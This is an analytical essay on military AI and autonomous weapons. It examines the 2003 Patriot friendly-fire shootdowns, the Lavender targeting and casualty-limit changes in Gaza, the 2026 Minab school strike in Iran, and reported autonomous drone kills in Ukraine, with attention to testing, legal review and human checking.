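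Overall accuracy is misleading here. The original model classifies 95% of the 10,000 fighters correctly. A model that never reported surrender would classify 99% correctly, but the drones would attack everyone who tried to surrender. A buyer should therefore ask what share of surrenders the model misses.

Measuring that share takes many surrenders. To show that the model misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 surrenders without a miss. If only 1% of fighters surrender, they would need about 300,000 ordinary encounters to see that many. Testers could stage the surrenders instead, but actors following a script may not behave like frightened soldiers who have never surrendered before.

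### Legal reviews and software updates

The weapons review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I covers only legality, so reviewers do not have to test whether a weapon obeys a general's casualty limit. A drone meant never to fire at people could pass even if it sometimes fired at enemy soldiers in tests, as long as it reliably spared civilians and soldiers who were hors de combat.

Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, considers stronger Article 36 reviews the easiest improvement because the mechanism already exists. She rates protecting civilians far beyond what the law requires as difficult, partly because commanders would need detailed, constantly updated information about the civilians around a target. Her ranking is plausible, but it means the easiest reform would do little to verify restraint beyond the law.

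Ordinary military testing is better suited to that, because it can compare a weapon's behavior with what its owner asked for. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, explain that the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons called for rigorous verification of hardware and software and realistic testing. If a weapon could not complete an attack in line with its operator's intentions, it was supposed to stop or ask for further human input. Those intentions can include limits stricter than the law, but testers can check the limits only if someone has written them down.

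Software updates complicate legal reviews because Article 36 applies to a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" but does not specify how much a weapon must change before it counts as new. Retraining the recognition model should probably prompt another review, since the drone might now mistake different people for soldiers, but correcting a spelling mistake on the operator's screen hardly needs one. Many updates fall between these, and the text leaves governments to judge them.

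An update can also invalidate evidence from earlier checks. A proof about the decision logic still holds if the update leaves the logic and its assumptions unchanged. But 3,000 trials of the old model without a failure do not establish that the new one is as reliable, because a model retrained to work better in fog may do worse at dusk. If a supplier issued a new model every week, testers would need about 156,000 trials a year to support the same claim about each version, and an army at war is unlikely to wait for that testing.

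Changes to restraints that go beyond the law may not prompt a legal review. If an army raises its casualty limit from zero to five, the weapon is the same and many attacks under the new limit may be lawful. A check of each mission, like the school's, could catch the change if someone wrote a query for it. Brutzman and colleagues also propose that commanders sign their orders digitally and keep a ledger of every message they exchange with their machines. Investigators could then see who had relaxed a limit and when, even if the law had never required that limit.

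## Automated air defence under time pressure: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Armies have used highly automated weapons in air defence for decades, because a missile can arrive before a person has worked out what it is. The failures of Patriot, a US Army system in service since 1984, are among the most fully documented in public records. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, although the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft.

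### How Patriot classifies what its radar sees

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station. A battalion command centre coordinates several batteries. The system must classify and identify each object that the radar follows, which is called a track. Classification means deciding whether the track is an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. Identification means labelling it unknown, friendly or hostile, the three categories in the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*.

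Patriot classifies an object on radar mainly by how it flies. To identify aircraft, it relies heavily on IFF ("identification friend or foe"), in which the battery sends a coded radio signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. Patriot also treats the lack of an answer as one sign of a hostile missile, so a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder can't identify itself through IFF and also looks more like a missile.

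In semi-automatic mode, Patriot cannot fire until a person authorises the attack. In automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition. In either mode, the crew can abort a missile in flight.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, considers the mode reasonable for Safeguard but too error-prone for the crowded lower airspace where Patriot operates. The Army at first told crews not to use it. But a person can't keep up with the steps needed to intercept a ballistic missile, and crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. By 1997 the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* instructed units to fight ballistic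 missiles in automatic mode because operators had very little time to decide.

### Weapons hold, weapons tight and weapons free

Air defence commanders state rules of engagement in short form by giving one of three weapons control orders. Each order specifies which labels make an aircraft a permitted target.

| Order | Friendly | Unknown | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Hold fire | May fire | May fire |
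| Weapons tight | Hold fire | Hold fire | May fire |
| Weapons hold | Hold fire | Hold fire | Hold fire unless ordered |

These orders are about as close to a machine setting as rules of engagement get. The software needs only the label and the current order, and a commander can tighten the rule for a whole force with two words. Weapons hold is a restraint beyond the law because it protects even enemy bombers that the law would let the battery attack, though commanders usually impose it to protect their own aircraft.

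All three orders have the same exception, which is that a unit may fire in self-defence.

Patriot's assigned task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that Patriot had no air defence role but could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. This was close to a permanent weapons hold for aircraft.

### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

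The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry into the first shootdown. At 2.48 a.m. local time, a Tornado with a crew of two was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. It was the second of a pair and was at about 18,000 feet, having just begun its descent.

A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no answer. The crew fired. The target was an RAF Tornado, and the Patriot missile killed both men aboard instantly.

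Patriot's computer misclassified a descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria were very broad, covering the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

Identification failed in both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. Ground crew had checked it before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. The battery could send the encrypted IFF signal, Mode 4, but had not loaded the codes for the simpler Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but they may have mattered less than that suggests, because a transponder without power would probably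 not have answered in Mode 1 either.

The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even with a failed transponder.

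The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the British board. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different things, such as the time since the track appeared and the time left once the computer had classified it. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and Patriot would probably have reclassified it. But waiting would have seemed very dangerous to a crew who thought a missile was coming at them.

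The crew followed the rules, and US Central Command concluded that it had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). It blamed the transponder for the misidentification. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot and how the Army used it. One was the self-defence rule, which the board judged too weak to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.

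### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as he flew back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Public accounts of how this happened differ.

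According to Central Command's findings, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

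In Hawley's 2017 account, no one ordered a launch. Radar interference had produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing the battle from the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so Patriot fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which uses its own seeker to find and hit its target. There was no ballistic missile, and Hawley believes the seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

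In both accounts, Patriot reported a missile that did not exist, and several people believed the report. If Central Command was right, the agreement between the batteries was misleading because they shared an error. If Hawley was right, the safeguard added after the Tornado helped to cause the second death. Making a launcher ready was harmless in semi-automatic mode but was a command to fire in automatic mode, and the officer either did not know or forgot which mode the batteries were in. The override in Arkin's ethical governor has a similar flaw, since its effect also depends on a state the operator may have lost track of.

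The accounts also differ on blame. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported a finding that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair hindsight. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Why the crews believed the machine

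Major General Michael Vane, then commander of the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory to explain what he called the operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley found that the Army had taught operators to trust the system. After Patriot's apparent success against the Scuds, its units valued reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question". Crews practised fixed drills and learned little about judging whether a track made sense. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

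Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training did not include warnings about it. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors, but never tested whether they could.

Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and when it goes wrong they need time to work out what is happening. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever mode it is set to.

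Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992 and it ignored him. But the British board also criticised the training, and the Defense Science Board found that operating procedures were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. Over-trust explains the shooting down of the Tornado less well than that of the F/A-18. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado received no transponder signal, had no wider picture of the airspace and had very little time, so even a sceptical operator would have had few grounds for overruling the computer.

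The crews also had good reason to trust Patriot against ballistic missiles, the task they had trained for. Iraq fired nine at areas Patriot was defending. Patriot engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* contrasts Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system to show how an organisation's training and policies affect reliance on automation. The Navy later had a similar accident, in December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected safely. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that investigators blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, which were also problems for the Patriot crews.

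### How a self-defence exception defeats a cautious setting

With ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and", the condition for firing at a track is

(the order permits this label) ∨ (the track is a missile ∧ it threatens the battery)

Weapons hold makes the first part false for every aircraft unless a commander orders an attack, but it does not affect the second part. If the computer wrongly classifies an aircraft as an incoming missile, the second part becomes true and the battery may fire even under weapons hold. The restraint therefore depends on the computer classifying the aircraft correctly or the crew noticing the mistake. Missile defence creates the same gap as self-defence, because an aircraft wrongly tracked as a ballistic missile also loses the order's protection.

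As with surrenders, false alarms are a problem here because the real cases are rare. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot had to stop only nine ballistic missiles. If Patriot had mistaken one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate), it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and almost a third of its missile reports would have been wrong. In practice, two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

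An army can make the exception harder to trigger, but each way of doing so has drawbacks. Narrower criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles would probably have saved the Tornado, but might miss a missile that nobody knew Iraq had. Requiring a second sensor to confirm the threat takes time and fails if both sensors produce the same error, as the two batteries apparently did. Removing the exception altogether is hardly an option for Patriot, because a battery has a crew inside it and often protects troops nearby.

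The Patriot shootdowns are an imperfect test of restraint beyond the law. The victims were friendly airmen, whom an army already wants to protect, and nobody decided that sparing them was too great a military disadvantage. Had the tracks been Iraqi missiles, shooting them down would have been lawful and sensible. The case therefore doesn't show whether an army would keep a limit meant to spare its enemies. It is better evidence about whether such a limit would work in software, because the failure was in identifying the target, which a system must do before it can apply any limit. Identification is likely to be harder with surrendering soldiers and civilians on the ground, who don't carry transponders as friendly aircraft do.

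People could also have intervened in both shootdowns, but they added little protection because they mostly saw the computer's classification, a missile symbol, and had little else to check it against. An unsupervised system would lack even that protection, though there would also be no crew to misunderstand an order to ready the launchers.

### What changed after 2003

The quickest change was to the rules. After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission for each engagement. This removed the authority under which a battery had killed the Tornado's crew, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can ask for permission. In his view, the order took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot launched no more missiles during the invasion, but Iraq fired no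 more ballistic missiles either, so the rule was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

The British inquiry recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning covering every kind of transponder failure. The Defense Science Board recommended fixing Mode 4, which had already performed poorly in many exercises. It also recommended safe return corridors for aircraft, better links between air defence systems, and more operator control over Patriot's major actions.

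The Army rewrote the software and tried a new battalion fire coordination centre, so that decisions would no longer depend on two people in a van. When the Army tested both in about 2006, Hawley's team found that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The test unit had been poorly prepared, so it is hard to tell how much the new design was to blame.

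Training improved somewhat. Crews now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to question the computer's classification, and the Army accepts that Patriot can be wrong. But by 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and crew members still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Hawley reported that the same kinds of error still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the test script.

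## Civilian casualty limits and AI-supported targeting in Gaza and Iran

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute or less to decide because they thought a missile was coming at them. Most of the people who approved air strikes in Gaza from October 2023, and in Iran from February 2026, were in no such danger. Their software recommended or ranked targets and people decided whether to attack, so these were decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons. The two campaigns provide evidence of what happens to casualty limits and checking time when a computer supplies more targets than an army could previously find, but little evidence of how a weapon behaves when nobody approves its attacks.

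### How Lavender selected people

The Gospel recommends buildings as targets, while another Israeli system, Lavender, recommended people. Most public knowledge of it comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

By their account, engineers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to either group's military wing. A book by the commander of Israel's intelligence Unit 8200 doesn't name Lavender, but it suggests evidence such a system could use, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Officers chose a threshold, and everyone rated above it went on a list of potential targets, which held about 37,000 people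 at its peak. Other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when a listed man entered his family's home, and the air force bombed the house, usually at night.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and judged 90% of them correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. If the 10% error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people on it did not belong to either military wing.

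A sample of several hundred is large enough to estimate an average error rate, but that rate applies only to the threshold in use at the time. One officer, whom +972 calls B., said they attacked people with lower ratings on days with too few targets. Those people were presumably more often innocent, so the error rate on those days was probably above 10%. The training data may also have hidden some errors. Another source said the data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants.

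### What a 20-second check can find

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, mainly making sure that the person was a man, since neither group has women in its military wing. This check could detect when a militant's wife had his phone, but not when he had given it to his son or brother, which B. said was the most common kind of mistake.

Before the war, officers had to cross-check evidence that someone was a senior militant, find his address and work out when he was at home. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* relays The Guardian's report that several people used to discuss each target and a legal adviser signed it off. This process was practical for a few dozen names. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could check 37,000 in about 206 hours. If each name took an hour, a hundred people working eight-hour days would need more than six weeks.

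That is slow, but a large intelligence service could probably manage it if it were willing to attack fewer people in the meantime. But B. recalled superiors shouting at the officers to bring more targets. Another officer said that when the pace of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes Renic and Schwarz's claim that "target expansion, not refinement, is the point and outcome of such systems".

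One officer defended the short checks, arguing that nobody has time in war to investigate every junior militant. B. trusted the statistics more than he trusted a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger can distort a soldier's judgement, so that is a reasonable argument for using the software, but it doesn't justify omitting a check that could have found the misassigned phones.

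### How the casualty limit moved

The Israeli military's casualty limit, like the American one, depended on the target's importance. According to +972's sources, the limit for low-ranking militants had previously been zero. Two of the officers said it was 15 or 20 civilians in the first weeks of the war.

The New York Times reported a similar figure in December 2024. According to Reuters' *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, the Times found that immediately after the Hamas attack of 7 October, mid-ranking officers gained the authority to order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. Israel Hayom (2024), reporting on the same investigation, gives the earlier limit as between zero and five. Officers could also now strike ordinary fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of only when they were alone outside (Daily Sabah, 2024).

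The limit then changed several times. B. said it dropped from 15 to five after about a week, which made attacks "really difficult", because officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was home. Commanders then raised it again. Reuters reports that the military halved the limit of 20 from November 2023. A strike on a house expected to kill ten civilians along with one junior fighter would be within a limit of 15 but would exceed a limit of five.

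| Period | Reported limit | Strike expected to kill ten civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 0 to 5 | Forbidden |
| From 7 October 2023 | 15 or 20 | Within the limit |
| About a week later, according to B. | 5 | Forbidden |
| After commanders raised it again | Not public | Depends on the new limit |
| From November 2023 | 10 | Within the limit |

The family and the fighter are the same in every row. B.'s complaint about the limit of five is good evidence that a low number restrains people who would rather attack, because they can't reinterpret it as they might reinterpret McChrystal's instruction to weigh the long-term cost of civilian deaths. But a single order can change the number for every target at once. A fixed number also leaves officers less room to add margins of safety, as they did in Afghanistan.

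Lavender's rating threshold was also adjustable, and its effect multiplies that of the casualty limit. If a lower threshold doubles the number of people listed and a higher casualty limit doubles the share of their homes that officers may bomb, the number of permitted strikes quadruples.

According to Common Dreams, an order of 8 October also set a daily limit, which let strikes endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Reuters reports that the military removed this limit. The limit per strike for senior commanders was so high that it barely restricted them. Both investigations found that the army had approved attacks expected to kill more than 100 civilians, and one of +972's sources put the figure at about 300 for an attack on the Hamas brigade commander Ayman Nofal.

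Israel Hayom reports that the military replaced close surveillance with statistical models, based on phone use, to estimate how many people were in a building. Such a model may count a family as absent when its phones have run out of power. The estimate also leaves out Lavender's selection errors, because a man the system wrongly marked is counted as the fighter rather than as a civilian.

### The military's reply and the strength of the evidence

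The Israeli military denied much of this. It told +972 that its systems are only auxiliary tools, that an analyst must independently verify each target, and that officers weigh the military advantage of each attack against the expected civilian harm. It denied having a kill list. According to The Conversation, it told The Guardian that Lavender was a database rather than an AI system for identifying militants. A report in the AI Incident Database quotes an earlier statement in which the military acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) notes the military's claim that the Gospel reduced civilian casualties.

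Country News reports that the military acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules had changed, but insisted that its methods were lawful. The evidence for the limit of about 20 is fairly strong, because the Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped to choose or vet targets.

The details about Lavender have weaker support. Four of the six officers gave the figure of 37,000, but B. is the main source for the 20-second check, the lowered threshold and the temporary limit of five. The officers also disagree about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs, while others said the army approved Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. With this evidence, nobody can yet say how many strikes followed the 20-second procedure. The disagreement doesn't discredit the officers,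 who worked in different places and saw different parts of the campaign.

### Lawfulness and extra restraint

A limit of 20 civilian deaths is neither lawful nor unlawful in itself, because the law still requires officers to judge whether each attack would cause excessive harm. The military maintains that its officers made that judgement. An officer in a target operations room, whom +972 calls A., described a blanket permission for every suspected junior militant and said that in practice the principle of proportionality "did not exist". If A. is right, the officers skipped the required judgement. Twenty civilian deaths would also be very hard to justify for fighters whom one officer called "garbage targets" because they were so unimportant.

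Three officers told +972 that the army used only unguided bombs against junior targets, to save expensive precision bombs for more important ones. A shortage of precision bombs can affect which precautions are feasible. But a target's unimportance is a poor reason to use the more destructive weapon, because the less he matters, the fewer civilian deaths an attack on him can justify.

The duty to verify targets depends on what is feasible, and officers who were waiting for a man to come home had more than 20 seconds to check. If the short checks happened as B. described, they are probably harder to defend legally than the casualty limit.

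Commanders abandoned restraint beyond the law at once after 7 October, whether or not their new methods were lawful. If the methods were lawful, as the military says, its earlier and much lower limit was stricter than the law required. If the critics are right, commanders gave up some of the legal minimum as well. According to The Jerusalem Post, a senior officer attributed the change to the belief that Israel faced an existential threat. Halving the limit in November restored some restraint, but Daily Sabah reports that the rules remained far looser than before the war.

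### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab. A letter from senators to Hegseth (U.S. Senate, 2026) gives the reported toll as at least 175 people, including about 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to Egypt Independent.

An official told NPR that a preliminary US military assessment had found the United States at fault for the missile strike on an Iranian school, and a formal investigation followed (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*). According to Just Security, the strike apparently happened because the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a military target, as it was once part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base. The building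 was fenced off between 2013 and 2016 and became a school with playgrounds and brightly painted walls.

The Decoder relays a Los Angeles Times report that a US intelligence analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that, according to CNN's three unnamed sources, the military's target-development software later warned users repeatedly to re-verify old intelligence, and officials ignored the warnings for "expediency".

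Investigators sent their findings to US Central Command in April, but officials then wanted further review, Egypt Independent reports. By July the administration had not directly accepted blame, according to the Associated Press (2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg story that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The account of the cause therefore rests largely on preliminary findings and unnamed officials.

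### What AI did and did not do

US forces used AI heavily in the campaign. Their main system was Maven, made by the software company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, and can suggest targets and weapons. It also uses Anthropic's language model Claude to summarise documents. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, Maven helped to identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. The Decoder reports that Maven suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

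*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the strike on target lists that people had compiled. The naval base had probably been on Central Command's list for years, so AI is unlikely to have first identified the site as a target, but Maven could still have moved it up the order of attack or recommended the weapon. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school, according to Air Force Times.

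Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software could have compared old and new satellite images or found the school online. It might well have done so if someone had asked it to. But a person had already spotted the school, as the 2019 note shows, so the main problem seems to have been getting that information into the database that planners used.

No casualty limit would have corrected the error. A planner who believes that a building belongs to a naval base may expect no civilian deaths there, so the strike would meet even a limit of zero. The failure also concerned what the law already requires, not restraint beyond it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The school had its own website, which supports that view.

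A stricter software rule might have helped, such as having the database block any strike on a target that nobody had verified within the past year. This requires only comparing two dates. The block would have delayed some lawful attacks, and officials in a hurry might also have overridden it, as they reportedly ignored the warnings. A two-person rule for overrides, like Arkin's, would at least have made someone take responsibility for them.

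### Checking targets at speed

On 16 September 2026 the US Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing in Washington on military AI. Its witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions, according to the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). According to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), they warned that targeting may move faster than people can check it and that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

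The officers' accounts from Gaza strongly support the warning. Minab supports it less clearly, because the wrong label had already been in the database for years, when nobody was rushed, before the campaign began. Speed probably mattered at the end, if officials skipped verification to save time.

The number of targets alone doesn't explain why nobody found the school's website. The United States had hit about 5,500 targets by 11 March (The Washington Post, 2026), or roughly 460 a day. If each target needed an hour of fresh checking, about 57 people working eight-hour days could have kept up. Difficult cases may take longer, and the estimate leaves out targets that the military checked but did not attack.

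More time for review helps only if reviewers have new information. Albergotti notes that people would also have reviewed the target in the day or two before the strike, but without comparing old and new satellite images, they had little reason to doubt the label. Like the Patriot crews, they could only confirm what the system already showed them.

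## Autonomous drones in Ukraine

In Gaza and Iran, a person approved each strike, however briefly. In Ukraine, that approval usually travels by radio, and each army jams the other's signals. Two cases became public in 2026 in which drones apparently chose what to attack with no link to an operator. Ukrainian drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers in the first case, and a Russian drone killed three civilians in the second. Most of the evidence in each case comes from one party.

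### How jamming raises the cost of human approval

The pilot of an attack drone usually steers using video from the drone. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies the drone uses, so the pilot loses the video, the controls or both. If a person must approve the strike and the link fails before they do, the drone has to turn back or crash.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army launches 100 drones and jamming cuts off 60 of them before their pilots have found a target. If every strike needs approval, at most 40 drones can attack. If the enemy adds jammers and cuts off 90, at most ten can attack under the same rule. The number of attacks the army gives up by requiring approval therefore depends largely on how much the enemy jams.

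Cheap machines make it easier to accept losing a drone, as Wood argued, but they do not solve the problem because the army still loses the attack.

The radio link can also endanger the pilot. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Russian developers who were building software to find enemy drone operators by locating their control links. A drone that transmits nothing does not expose its crew to this kind of tracking.

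An army can keep human control of a drone without radio by steering it through a fibre-optic cable. Jammers cannot affect the cable, but its length limits the drone's range. The other options are to have a person choose the target before the radio link fails, or to let the drone choose it.

### Homing on a chosen target and selecting one

So far, both armies have used machine vision on a large scale only at the end of an attack, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the exiled Russian news outlet's summary of a New York Times investigation. In this technique, called homing, a pilot picks out a truck on the screen, and the software tracks it and steers towards it even if the link fails. Because a person chose that particular truck, the drone is not an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition. After the link fails, nobody can call off the attack if an ambulance pulls up beside the truck, but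 that period usually lasts only seconds.

A drone that selects its own target flies to an area and attacks something there that matches its target profile. The person who launches it approves the area and perhaps a type of object. How much this differs from homing depends on what is in the area. If the area contains one tank and nothing else that fits the profile, the person has in effect chosen the tank, but if it contains a village, the person has left most of the decision to the machine.

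Drones are often called "autonomous" whether they select targets or only home on them. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use a drone called the Lupynis-10-TFL-1 and describes it as autonomous, but that description alone doesn't show which of the two it does.

### The test near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026 New Scientist reported that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers in a test about two years earlier. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) reports that the test involved ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. They flew several kilometres to a preselected area, then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode".

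From then on nobody could see what the drones saw or call them back. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Crews later flew piloted drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", Tom's Hardware reports. Kokhanovskyy said his company had not repeated the trial.

On this account, the drones did not distinguish between the things they found inside the area. They would have attacked a medic, a wounded man or a lost Ukrainian patrol as readily as a rifleman, and a soldier could not have surrendered to them. The choice of area was therefore the only safeguard for protected people. That might be enough in a stretch of trench that scouts have watched for days, but even there the fighting itself would leave wounded soldiers in the area.

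The date of the test is uncertain. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) puts it around mid-2024, while SOFX places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because by mid-2024 Russian forces were the attackers at Chasiv Yar.

UNITED24 Media, an outlet backed by the Ukrainian government, reports in *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* that Kokhanovskyy's word is the only public evidence that the test killed anyone. He sells drones, so he has a commercial reason to describe them as deadly. The inspection is also limited evidence, because two bodies and a damaged truck do not show what the soldiers were doing when they died, or which weapon hit them in an area where both armies were firing constantly. Small Wars Journal sensibly writes "if confirmed", but the legal scholar Castellanos-Jankiewicz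 goes further than the evidence supports by treating the deaths as established in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026).

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small Russian fixed-wing drone, flew at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). The explosion killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) attributes its account of how the drone worked to Ukrainian officers, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage.

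They believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and that it picked the exact object to hit when it got close, for instance the propane tanks. Meduza lists their reasons:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The drone that killed the three people was one of about six flying together, and none of them was transmitting.
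- Inside the drones was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software.
- The computer was not encrypted. It held pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that showed which kinds of target it had learned to recognise.

The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone. They don't show that it selected a target, because a missile on a preset course needs no operator either. The terrain pictures don't show this either, since they only help with navigation. The evidence for target selection is mainly the code, which only the Ukrainian side has described. Reporters from The New York Times saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the computers inside, but their article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians.

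Even if the Ukrainian account is entirely right, the drone killed these people because it failed to clear a building on its way to something else, as a simple missile might have done, and not because it selected them as targets. The lack of human control may still have mattered, since a pilot with a working video link might have steered around the wall, or seen the people and turned away.

The drone was apparently limited to attacking one type of object in one place. Neither limit protected anyone, because the place was a city petrol station and the object was probably a tank of flammable gas. A petrol station might be a lawful target if it fuelled army vehicles, but the attacker would still have to consider the risk to customers. Whoever programmed the drone had to judge both the station's military use and that risk before launch.

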